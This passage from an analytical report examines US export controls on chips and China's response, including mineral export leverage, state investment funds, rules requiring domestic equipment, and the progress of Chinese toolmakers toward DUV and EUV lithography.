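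Lenders reacted within days. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported on 18 November that Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on chip exports to a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital owns. The loan is partly for Malaysian data centres that serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the banks have delayed sharing it among other lenders. According to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026), at least one bank declined a $372 million loan for a data centre serving Alibaba, and a fund withdrew from a $300 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre expected to serve Tencent. Bankers also paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would use.

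These four loans total about $7.8 billion. Banks have lent more than $49 billion to data-centre companies in Asia and the Pacific since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). Reportedly, none of the four borrowers had lost its deal altogether by late November (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, 2026). But lenders increasingly want to see an export licence before they release money for chips. The rule can therefore stop a project before its owner has ordered anything, even if Washington would eventually have granted the licence.

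The damage will probably vary by company. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are best placed because they invested early in Chinese data centres and hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent computing power from those rivals.

### Minerals as bargaining power

Besides using stopgaps to cope, China tried to weaken the controls by restricting exports that the United States and its allies needed. It produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, most of its germanium and about 90% of its refined rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and factory machines. Buyers cannot quickly replace a supplier of that size.

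China announced licensing for gallium and germanium in July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its controls on immersion machines. The United States still tightened its own controls in October 2023 and December 2024.

Rare earths proved more effective. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them and magnets that contain them. Within weeks some carmakers, including Ford, had to stop production lines. By July Washington had again allowed sales of chip design software to China and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the Nvidia sales were required to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, according to Patel and colleagues. His statement is unusually direct evidence that the rare earth controls led Washington to allow the chip sales, though Nvidia had also lobbied hard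 for them.

A second confrontation began in late September, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making chips at 14 nm and below. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, along with its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended the ownership rule for a year.

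China had used its controls on mineral exports to stop a new restriction and regain access to some products it had recently lost. The restrictions on HBM and EUV machines stayed in place, and the truce did not prevent the remote-access rule a year later. China kept its April 2025 licensing system, so it could slow mineral shipments again.

China's bargaining power from rare earths may shrink as China uses it, as Hirschman's argument would predict for American chips. By July 2025, China's export controls had begun to create captive demand for its competitors. That month, the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

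### Time bought and time lost

The TSMC dies let Huawei keep selling AI chips and improving the software that runs on them while SMIC worked on its yields. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of the year. The imported HBM helped for a shorter period, since they forecast that it would run out before CXMT could replace it.

Foreign machines helped Chinese chipmakers but took some business from Chinese toolmakers. Each etching machine that CXMT imported in 2024 was an order that a Chinese supplier could have learned from. Imported lithography machines displaced much less domestic work, because no Chinese company had a comparable immersion machine in commercial production.

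Finished foreign chips mostly postponed domestic production, whether Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented them. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Customers with Nvidia chips had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. The Chinese government's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 suggests that it saw the same problem. Lau, whose company needs the chips, also expects the American controls to "speed up" the domestic industry.

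But taking foreign chips away helps Chinese suppliers only if they can make more chips themselves. In November 2026 SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Ho. Suppliers cannot increase output much until new factories open, so AI companies lose computing power in the meantime.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that if Washington enforced its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, the United States would have 12 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 it would have 17 times as much if Chinese chip production grew slowly, and 5 times as much if it grew quickly.

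## How does China organise the building of substitutes?

Chinese toolmakers received state money long before the export controls but had few customers. Since 2022, the controls and the Chinese government's purchasing rules have brought them customers.

### Goals and deadlines

Before 2008, Chinese companies made almost none of the main machines for 300 mm wafers, the size that modern factories use. A new factory in China had to buy about half its equipment from the United States, according to Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan*. The state then began a research programme that supported more than 200 companies. Chinese toolmakers' combined sales rose from 1.7 billion yuan in 2008 to 85.3 billion in 2024, an average growth rate of about 28% a year.

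Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, covered ten priority sectors. Chips were the only one in which China missed its targets, according to *China's Industrial Policy Steamroller in Motion* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025). China did better in chipmaking equipment, where its toolmakers held a 35% share in 2025, above the plan's target of 30%, by CSIS's count.

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030. The version the government released in March 2026 called for faster development of "key equipment, materials and components" but did not mention lithography, Pan and Chen reported for Reuters. In September, two ministries published a more detailed plan for the electronics industry. They ranked "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among the tasks for strengthening the industry's foundations, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor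 push in new five-year plan* (2026). The "full chain" runs from design software to materials and packaging.

The main numerical target in the September plan is for the whole electronics industry to reach revenue of more than 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion yuan more than now. A factory that assembles phones with foreign chips therefore helps to meet it.

### What the percentages count

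Published figures for China's self-sufficiency in chips differ widely, often because they measure different things. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 16.7%, by value, of the chips the country bought in 2021. But foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned many of those factories, and companies headquartered in China made only 6.6% of the chips the country bought.

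Export figures raise the same problem. China exported chips worth $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026). Customs officials count chips by the country they ship from, so the total includes memory from Samsung's factory in Xi'an. The total also rises when memory prices rise.

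The Chinese share of a factory's equipment depends on whether it is measured by number of machines or by spending. If a factory buys 60 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 40 foreign ones at $10 million each, 60% of its machines are Chinese but only 23% of its spending is. In 2025 Chinese state-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The orders were worth about 850 million yuan, or roughly $290,000 each. Most must have been for parts, because a single advanced lithography machine costs tens of millions of dollars.

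The share also depends on which machines are counted. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, relayed an estimate in April 2026 that domestic machines make up 15% to 30% of the equipment in Chinese factories, below CSIS's 35%. This may be because factories still contain machines bought years ago, while a market share covers one year's purchases. The share varies widely by type of machine. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* gives domestic shares of over 80% for machines that strip off photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in lithography), 20% to 30% for thin-film deposition and below 5% for lithography.

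China can have a high share of domestic equipment and still depend on imported parts. Statisticians count an etching machine made in China as domestic even if its vacuum pumps and power supplies are imported, and Ye and colleagues find that Chinese parts often fail to meet toolmakers' standards.

### State money

The central government invests mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The finance ministry and several state companies launched it in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204.2 billion, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion ($49 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. The funds buy shares in companies and hope to sell them later at a profit.

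The first fund put about two-thirds of its money into chip factories and only about 6% into equipment and materials. The factories then bought mostly foreign machines. The third fund had begun investing by March 2026. In *从“四连冠”看中国“芯”的攀登*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Sun (2026) expected it to help with equipment and materials as well as advanced manufacturing.

Provinces and cities invest through guidance funds, which work much like venture capital. Local governments and companies compete, and Beijing later consolidates the winners into national champions, Duchâtel and colleagues write. Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen also subsidise the first test production of new chip designs, according to Sun. The competition encourages bold promises. In January 2026 Zhejiang province set a five-year target of making "homegrown" chips and equipment at 7 to 3 nm, CSIS reports, although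 no Chinese company yet sells a lithography machine suited to those nodes.

### Rules that create customers

In 2025, officials began telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment for any new capacity must be Chinese. Chipmakers must show that they meet this requirement through their procurement tenders when they apply for permission to build or expand, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make exceptions where domestic supply is limited and are more lenient with advanced production lines. One source said officials eventually want factories to use only Chinese equipment. The government has not published the rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether the half is measured by number of machines or by spending.

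The rule covers many machines that Washington still allows American companies to sell. Some of the shift to Chinese suppliers since 2022 is therefore Beijing's choice, though the controls made it easier to justify to chipmakers. Lu, in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, had urged Chinese chip companies to buy from one another and predicted that American controls would make this easier.

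Buyers of finished chips face similar pressure. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027, according to CSIS. In November 2025 the government began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, Duchâtel and colleagues report. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

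### How a factory adopts an unproven machine

A chipmaker has good reason to refuse a cheap but unproven machine. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a fault in one can ruin the work of all the others. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a wafer goes through 500 steps and each spoils one wafer in 10,000, about 95% of wafers survive. If the factory moves 50 of those steps to machines that spoil one wafer in 1,000, survival falls to about 91%. A factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month would then lose about 2,100 more each month, which at $3,000 a wafer would cost it about $75 million a year.

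But the toolmaker cannot find many of these faults until a factory has run the machine for months. Before the controls, few Chinese factories were willing to do this. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance".

Trials start with small batches. Richard Chang, SMIC's founder, recommends up to 100 wafers, to limit the loss if the results are bad. The factory's engineers check for stray particles, measure whether results drift over time and record how often the machine stops. The toolmaker then adjusts the hardware or settings before the next run. Trials of an etching or deposition machine on an advanced line usually take 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware. If the machine passes, the chipmaker can order more, and the toolmaker can use what it has learned to attempt a harder process. Naura, for example,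 got its etching machines into 14 nm production before it began trials on SMIC's 7 nm line, Reuters reported in December 2025.

Chinese suppliers also entered the factories through repairs. Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China after the 2023 restrictions, so Naura developed replacements for the chucks that hold the wafers. The loss of service also made foreign machines riskier to buy. SMIC reportedly has some idle because it cannot get parts or engineers for them.

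Even so, Chinese chipmakers hesitate to use domestic machines. In May 2026 Chang appeared on state television with Gerald Yin, the head of AMEC, to urge them to give these machines more time on production lines. Yin, whose company sells competing machines, complained that customers choose foreign ones out of habit. He also pointed out that even new machines from the world's largest suppliers can need two or three years of tuning.

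The first chipmaker to try a new domestic machine bears most of the cost of the trial, while its rivals can later buy the improved version, so each has a reason to let another go first. A rule that makes every chipmaker buy domestic equipment reduces this problem, but it also forces some to accept machines that are not ready.

### Naura and AMEC

Naura, a state-backed company in Beijing, makes machines for many stages of chip production. AMEC, in Shanghai, became known for etching. The table shows their revenue in billions of yuan. The figures are from Stock Analysis' *NAURA Technology Group Co., Ltd. (SHE:002371)* and *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China (SHA:688012)*, except AMEC's 2025 figure, which is from Tom's Hardware.

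| Year | Naura | Growth | AMEC | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.7 | 60% | 3.1 | 37% |
| 2022 | 14.7 | 52% | 4.7 | 53% |
| 2023 | 22.1 | 50% | 6.3 | 32% |
| 2024 | 30.1 | 36% | 9.1 | 45% |
| 2025 | 39.4 | 31% | 12.4 | 37% |

Both companies roughly quadrupled their sales in four years, but they were already growing quickly before October 2022. AMEC's revenue had grown by an average of more than 35% a year over the decade to 2022, according to *Chinese Chip Gear Leader AMEC Posts Record Annual Revenue* (Xu, 2023). If it had kept growing at 35% from 2021, AMEC would have sold about 10.3 billion yuan of equipment in 2025. It sold 12.4 billion, a fifth more.

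That gap is a poor measure of what the controls did. AMEC might have slowed down without them, since a large company usually finds it harder than a small one to keep growing by 35% a year. On the other hand, Chinese chipmakers were building many new factories and would have bought more machines anyway. Naura's ranking is better evidence that it gained ground. It rose from eighth among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind only ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

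AMEC is using its position in etching to enter other markets. By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 process chambers, the sealed compartments where machines treat wafers, on over 220 production lines. Yin said in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) that the company had developed 54 types of equipment and planned to offer more than 100 within five years, partly by buying other companies.

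### Huawei as coordinator

A factory can try an etching machine from Naura without changing much else. Lithography is harder to organise because the light source, lenses and moving wafer stage come from different suppliers and must work together with nanometre precision. China had companies working on these parts, but none could direct the whole effort, according to Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein, cited in Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*.

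Huawei has taken on much of the organising. It invests in makers of components and persuades chipmakers to test the finished machines. The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* quotes a description of this as a "project management role". Huawei has a strong motive because it needs more advanced chips than SMIC can make for it. As a major customer, it can also persuade SMIC to risk a trial more easily than a small toolmaker could.

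The main machine in this effort is an immersion DUV scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company spun out of the toolmaker SiCarrier. SMIC was testing it in September 2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), and a year later Huawei was also testing it on its production lines.

SiCarrier's main investor is a fund backed by the Shenzhen government, which also supports the Huawei-linked chipmakers PengXinWei and SwaySure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full spectrum of chipmaking equipment*. The Financial Times has reported close technical and business ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, but Huawei denies any affiliation. The evidence for Huawei's role in lithography also comes largely from the Financial Times, so other outlets that repeat it add little independent support.

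Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees chip policy, supports Huawei's leading role, according to American Affairs, a US policy journal, but other companies are wary of Huawei's growing power. SMIC has come under pressure to push its foreign machines to their limits to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

### Waste, failure and corruption

Readily available funding attracted some companies that could not make chips. The best-known failure is Hongxin, which started in Wuhan in 2017 with plans to invest about 128 billion yuan in advanced chip production. It hired a former TSMC executive, Chiang Shang-yi, to run the project and bought an ASML lithography machine, which it soon mortgaged to a local bank. The company ran out of money in 2020 and never began commercial production. Tsinghua Unigroup, then the parent of YMTC, defaulted on its bonds the same year after many acquisitions.

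In July 2022, anti-corruption investigators announced cases against Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, a former head of the company that managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup's former chairman, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. Unigroup's chip businesses survived under new owners, so the state did not lose everything it had invested.

Duplication is a more lasting problem. Ye and colleagues found that China had more than five competing companies in almost every type of equipment it had learned to make. They blame stock-market profits, local subsidies and the American controls. Because the controls made it hard to progress below 14 nm, companies expanded into products that other Chinese firms already sold. They also accuse some unnamed companies of using their power in the supply chain to seize resources and copy mature domestic products.

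Competition is now reducing toolmakers' profit margins. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) analyses ten Chinese toolmakers. Nine increased their revenue by between 14% and 49% in the first half of 2026, but most of them did not improve their gross margins. AMEC's gross margin had already fallen by 1.9 percentage points in 2025, to 39.2%. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributes the pressure on margins mainly to a price war among Chinese suppliers.

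Duchâtel and colleagues report that many Chinese analysts see overcapacity as deliberate, with the government tolerating waste for a time so that competition can select the strongest companies. That argument is more convincing for etching, where several companies can each build a complete machine, than for lithography, where rival projects would divide the few engineers in China with the right experience.

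### The call for a Chinese ASML

In early 2026 several of the industry's leaders made a similar complaint in public. *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) described Chinese chip companies as suffering from "small scale, dispersion, and weakness". Wang Yangyuan, the lead author, co-founded SMIC, and his co-authors included the heads of Naura, YMTC and Empyrean, China's leading maker of chip design software.

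They argued that China had made breakthroughs in EUV light sources, optics and wafer stages, but at separate institutions. ASML's EUV machine contains about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and they described the company as merely the integrator. They therefore wanted the government to create a Chinese equivalent of ASML with the authority to allocate money and people across institutions, Pan and Chen reported. They also asked for public test lines where suppliers could try out new machines and materials, which would reduce the risk to commercial factories.

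The authors have interests of their own. They recommended mergers, and a large company such as Naura would be more likely to buy smaller rivals than to be bought. None of them works for Huawei, which was already developing a coordinating role like the one they described. Still, company heads had little to gain by exaggerating their industry's weaknesses, so their criticism is more credible than the optimism in state media.

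Their goals for 2030 were stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line using only Chinese equipment, according to heise's *Chinese physicists demand their own ASML*. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Global Times in September that China should be able to solve its "choke points" in chips by the end of that year. A trial 7 nm line would fall well short of that. TSMC plans to start 1.4 nm production in 2028.

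## How far have Chinese chipmaking machines come?

China has at least one serious toolmaker for every step of chipmaking except lithography, as Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* found in 2025. Chinese factories still spend most of their equipment money with foreign suppliers.

Published estimates of the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025 differ. The China Semiconductor Industry Association put it at 35%, up from 25% a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021. According to an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026), the figure of about 23% is a share of one year's spending, while 35% is a share of the machines installed in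 factories.

China's share should be higher when measured by number of machines than by spending, but its share of installed machines can hardly rise by ten points in a year. For that to happen, even if a fifth of the machines in Chinese factories were new, three-quarters of those would have to be Chinese. The spending figure is the safer guide to how much business Chinese toolmakers have won.

### Tool by tool

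Lithography machines and the photoresists they use come in generations named after their light: i-line (365 nm), KrF (248 nm) and ArF (193 nm). ArF machines can be dry or immersion.

The machine shares in the table are 2025 estimates from Yole Group. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, gives higher figures from the industry association for etching and deposition, at more than 40%. The photoresist figure comes from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). The table gives only an upper limit for design software, because Xinhua reported in 2025 that the three big foreign suppliers held more than 70% of the Chinese market. The nodes are approximate and come largely from suppliers' own accounts.

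| Equipment or material | Chinese share of the Chinese market | Most advanced node served | Main remaining import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Over 30% (with etching) | 28 nm, with 14 nm in development | Japanese machines for advanced chips |
| Etching | Over 30% | 14 nm, with trials at 7 nm | American and Japanese machines for the deepest, narrowest holes |
| Deposition | Over 30% | 14 nm | Machines that build films one atomic layer at a time |
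| Inspection and measurement | About 12% | 28 nm | KLA's defect-finding machines |
| Lithography | Under 5%, mostly for packaging | About 110 nm, with 28 nm in trials | ASML's immersion machines |
| Photoresist | Under 1% for KrF and ArF | Mostly older nodes that use i-line | Japanese KrF and ArF resists |
| Design software | Under 30% | 14 nm, by Huawei's account | Complete American software suites for advanced chips |

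Some sources claim more progress than the table shows. *China Exceeds Semiconductor Equipment Goals* (2026), from the small news site Catenaa, reports that a "5-nanometre-grade" etching machine from AMEC has entered validation, the testing a machine must pass before it is used in production.

Inspection gets less attention than lithography, but weak inspection tools also limit what a factory can make. Engineers raise yield by finding defects and tracing them to the step that caused them. If they cannot see the smallest defects, they learn less from each wafer, including those printed on foreign lithography machines.

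Even with its own lithography machines, China would still depend on foreign photoresist. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts the Chinese share of resist for ArF immersion machines below 1%. A factory with a Chinese scanner could therefore still have to stop if Japan withheld photoresist.

The machines rank in the same order by Chinese companies' share of world sales. In 2025 these companies had 12.6% of the world market for polishing machines, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026). If Chinese factories buy between a quarter and a third of the world's lithography machines, that 0.2% equals less than 1% of their spending on these machines. Yole's estimate is higher partly because it includes the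 simpler machines used in packaging. The world figures also omit any machines that a group such as Huawei builds only for its own use.

Lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, Nikkei Asia reports. A typical factory that bought all its other machines from Chinese suppliers would still spend about a quarter of its equipment budget abroad. Flash memory makers can replace more of their foreign equipment than most chipmakers can, because they increase storage capacity by stacking layers and etching deep holes through them, which relies less on lithography. YMTC is aiming for 70% domestic equipment, but its advanced memory still depends on foreign machines (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

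### Why etching advanced first

An etching machine removes material from a wafer with electrically charged gas. A factory can try a Chinese one on a single undemanding step and go back to the old machine if the results are bad. A lithography machine has to line up each pattern with the layers beneath it to within a few nanometres, and an alignment error spoils the chip however well the other machines work.

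Chinese toolmakers could also get help with etching that was not available for lithography. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the settings they use on leading foreign machines so that local suppliers can tune their own. These settings are useful only if the supplier already has a machine that basically works. SMIC and CXMT accepted significant yield losses to keep trying domestic equipment, according to Nikkei Asia's unnamed sources.

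China also bought some of its expertise. In 2016 the state-backed investor Beijing E-Town acquired Mattson Technology, an American company that now leads the world in machines for stripping photoresist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the purchase as one reason for China's gains in etching and cleaning. No comparable lithography company was for sale. In 2013 ASML had bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, and in 2016 it took a stake of nearly 25% in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics.

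Finally, the controls created more demand for Chinese etching machines than for Chinese scanners. Without EUV, factories needed extra rounds of etching, but they could still buy many of ASML's immersion scanners. AI Futures Project argues that a Chinese chipmaker does better with an ASML scanner whenever it can get one, because yield and speed are both higher.

CSET found that Chinese companies' share of the world market for dry etching rose by nine percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 11%. American companies still had 59%. China's share was below 1% in atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips need, so there are machines it can barely make even in the fields where it is doing well.

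### SMEE's long record

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on DUV lithography since its founding in 2002 and built a prototype 90 nm machine, using dry ArF light, in 2011. The Made in China 2025 roadmap called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. AI Futures Project finds no commercial sales of SMEE's 90 nm machine since 2011.

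An earlier KrF machine brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. SMEE's steady customers were packaging companies, whose patterns are much coarser, and in 2025 it moved that business into a separate company called AMIES. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that he had seen an SMEE machine at a customer's factory that still did not work properly after a year there.

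SMEE now says it has overcome this problem, at least for older types of light. In November 2026 it exhibited a cutaway model of its new dry scanners, the KrF SSC800 and the i-line SSB800. According to a company statement published by Shanghai Securities News, several machines are running stably at leading Chinese logic and memory factories. SMEE says the machines have processed more than 10 million wafers and are available more than 92% of the time. It puts the Chinese share of key components above 90%, a figure that DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground* (2026) also attributes to the company.

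Six scanners could expose about 10 million wafers in a year. Each would handle about 1.6 million if it exposed 200 wafers an hour and ran 92% of the time, and if a wafer is counted again each time it returns for another layer. SMEE has not disclosed its customers or the number of machines. The remaining tenth of the components could include the hardest to replace.

The new machines would still be useful in a factory making advanced chips, since many layers are coarse enough for KrF or i-line, but they cannot print the fine layers. With an NA of 0.8 and the k of 0.3 used earlier, a KrF machine can print a half-pitch of about 93 nm, more than twice that of an immersion machine.

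Evidence for SMEE's own immersion machine, the SSA800, is much weaker. TrendForce reported in February 2026 that SMEE's 28 nm immersion systems had reached verification, but four months later AI Futures Project judged that the SSA800 existed mostly in statements and rumours. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then deleted the post. Two years later, a government contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its name revived the rumour, but that machine appears to have been a KrF model.

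### The first immersion machines

Yuliangsheng has got further and already has an immersion scanner in testing at SMIC and Huawei. In July 2026, Reuters identified a little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, as the maker of China's first series-produced immersion machines.

Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. The Information, an American technology news site, reported these plans, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Both the plans and the claim that production has begun come from unnamed sources. Reuters' source added that the machine needs further testing and remains far from matching ASML's.

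Company records provide firmer evidence of the project's funding. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan, about $1 billion. Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng and, according to Reuters' source, has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reports about the Yuliangsheng scanner and the Aishengna machines therefore probably describe one programme rather than two separate successes.

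ASML makes about 130 comparable machines a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Aishengna's planned output would be about 4% of that in 2026 and 15% in 2027. It is fairer to compare this output with China's own needs. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. The roughly 20 machines Aishengna plans for 2027 would be a serious contribution if they worked as well as the imports.

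Nobody outside the project has published the machines' speed or reliability. If a Chinese machine exposed half as many good wafers a day as an ASML one, 20 of them would match the output of ten ASML machines. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote in July that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with another.

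Overlay also determines whether a 28 nm machine can make 7 nm chips. The machine's lens may print lines as fine as ASML's, but a small shift between interleaved patterns can ruin a 7 nm layer. AI Futures Project compares the Yuliangsheng prototype to ASML's systems from about 2007. In 2015, ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, which China has imported in large numbers and can use to make 7 nm chips.

The Financial Times reported in September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Yuliangsheng's scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). If both accounts are true, Yuliangsheng must have obtained the lenses indirectly, perhaps from older machines. That might provide enough lenses for prototypes, but production would depend on how many more the company could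 find.

### How an EUV machine works

Immersion machines and EUV machines have little in common inside. An EUV machine makes its light from droplets of molten tin. One laser pulse flattens a droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that it gives off light at 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the scanner. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where an immersion machine has lenses.

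Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even a good one reflects only about 70% of the light. The losses multiply:

share of light left = 0.7ⁿ

Here n is the number of reflections. With eleven, including one off the mask that holds the circuit pattern, about 2% of the light reaches the wafer. If each mirror reflected 65% instead, less than 1% would. A small fault in the coatings can therefore halve a factory's output. The mirrors must also be extremely smooth, because bumps scatter the light and blur the pattern.

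The light falls on the wafer as a narrow strip, and the mask and wafer move past it in opposite directions. The mask moves four times as fast because the optics shrink its pattern to a quarter of the size. Nikkei Asia reports that in ASML's newest machine, the stage carrying the wafer holds its position to less than a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second.

### The prototype and the 15-watt source

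In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen, with extensive help from Huawei, had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. In August 2026, James still described it as a prototype that had not produced any.

The builders took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediary companies that concealed the real customer. They also used parts from the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and rebuilt them. People in the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. All this comes from unnamed sources, but the details are specific and do not flatter the project, which makes them more believable than a press release.

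AI Futures Project considers the Chinese machine comparable to the test machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, rather than to ASML's first full prototype from 2010, because the Chinese machine relies mainly on foreign components. The team has shown that it can assemble a light source and optics into one system, but this doesn't show that Chinese companies can make those parts.

Langdao Silex, a start-up that came out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, exhibited a prototype EUV light source in Shanghai in October 2026. The prototype has an output of more than 15 watts and 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company's product page lists a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous running. These figures are the company's own, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source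 Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) could not confirm that the model on the page was the one on display.

ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), and it has at least doubled their power since. Exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so a 15-watt source needs about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one. If a wafer needed 10 seconds of light at 250 watts and 15 seconds of handling, the machine would process 144 wafers an hour at 250 watts and about 20 at 15 watts.

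Even that comparison may favour Langdao. The company claims that its source converts more than 2% of the laser's energy into EUV light, so a 1,000-watt laser would produce about 20 watts at the plasma. The collecting mirror normally loses much of that light. The 15 watts may therefore be closer to what the plasma emits than to the power that enters the scanner, which is the figure ASML quotes.

A more powerful laser would help, but at Langdao's present efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a laser of nearly 17,000 watts. More power also means more heat and more tin splashing towards the mirror. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. One hundred hours is about four days, but a factory needs its machines to run for months. A weak source could still be useful for testing mirrors, masks and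 photoresists, which China also has to develop.

Other Chinese projects avoid the tin plasma. A Tsinghua group wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, but the project is at an early stage. In 2025, officials in Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine that draws lines 8 nm wide without a mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the machine cannot replace EUV because it draws a circuit point by point, which is far too slow for mass production.

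### From light to a working factory

After a lithography machine first produces light, it must print a sharp pattern on a wafer, then align dozens of layers well enough to make a working chip. A chipmaker then has to run it for months in a factory before the chipmaker and the machine's manufacturer can raise its speed and yield enough to make it profitable to use.

ASML's experience shows how long the later steps can take. The company shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006 and its first model for high-volume production in 2017. TSMC and Samsung began using EUV commercially in 2019. The table shows how far the Chinese machines have progressed through the same steps.

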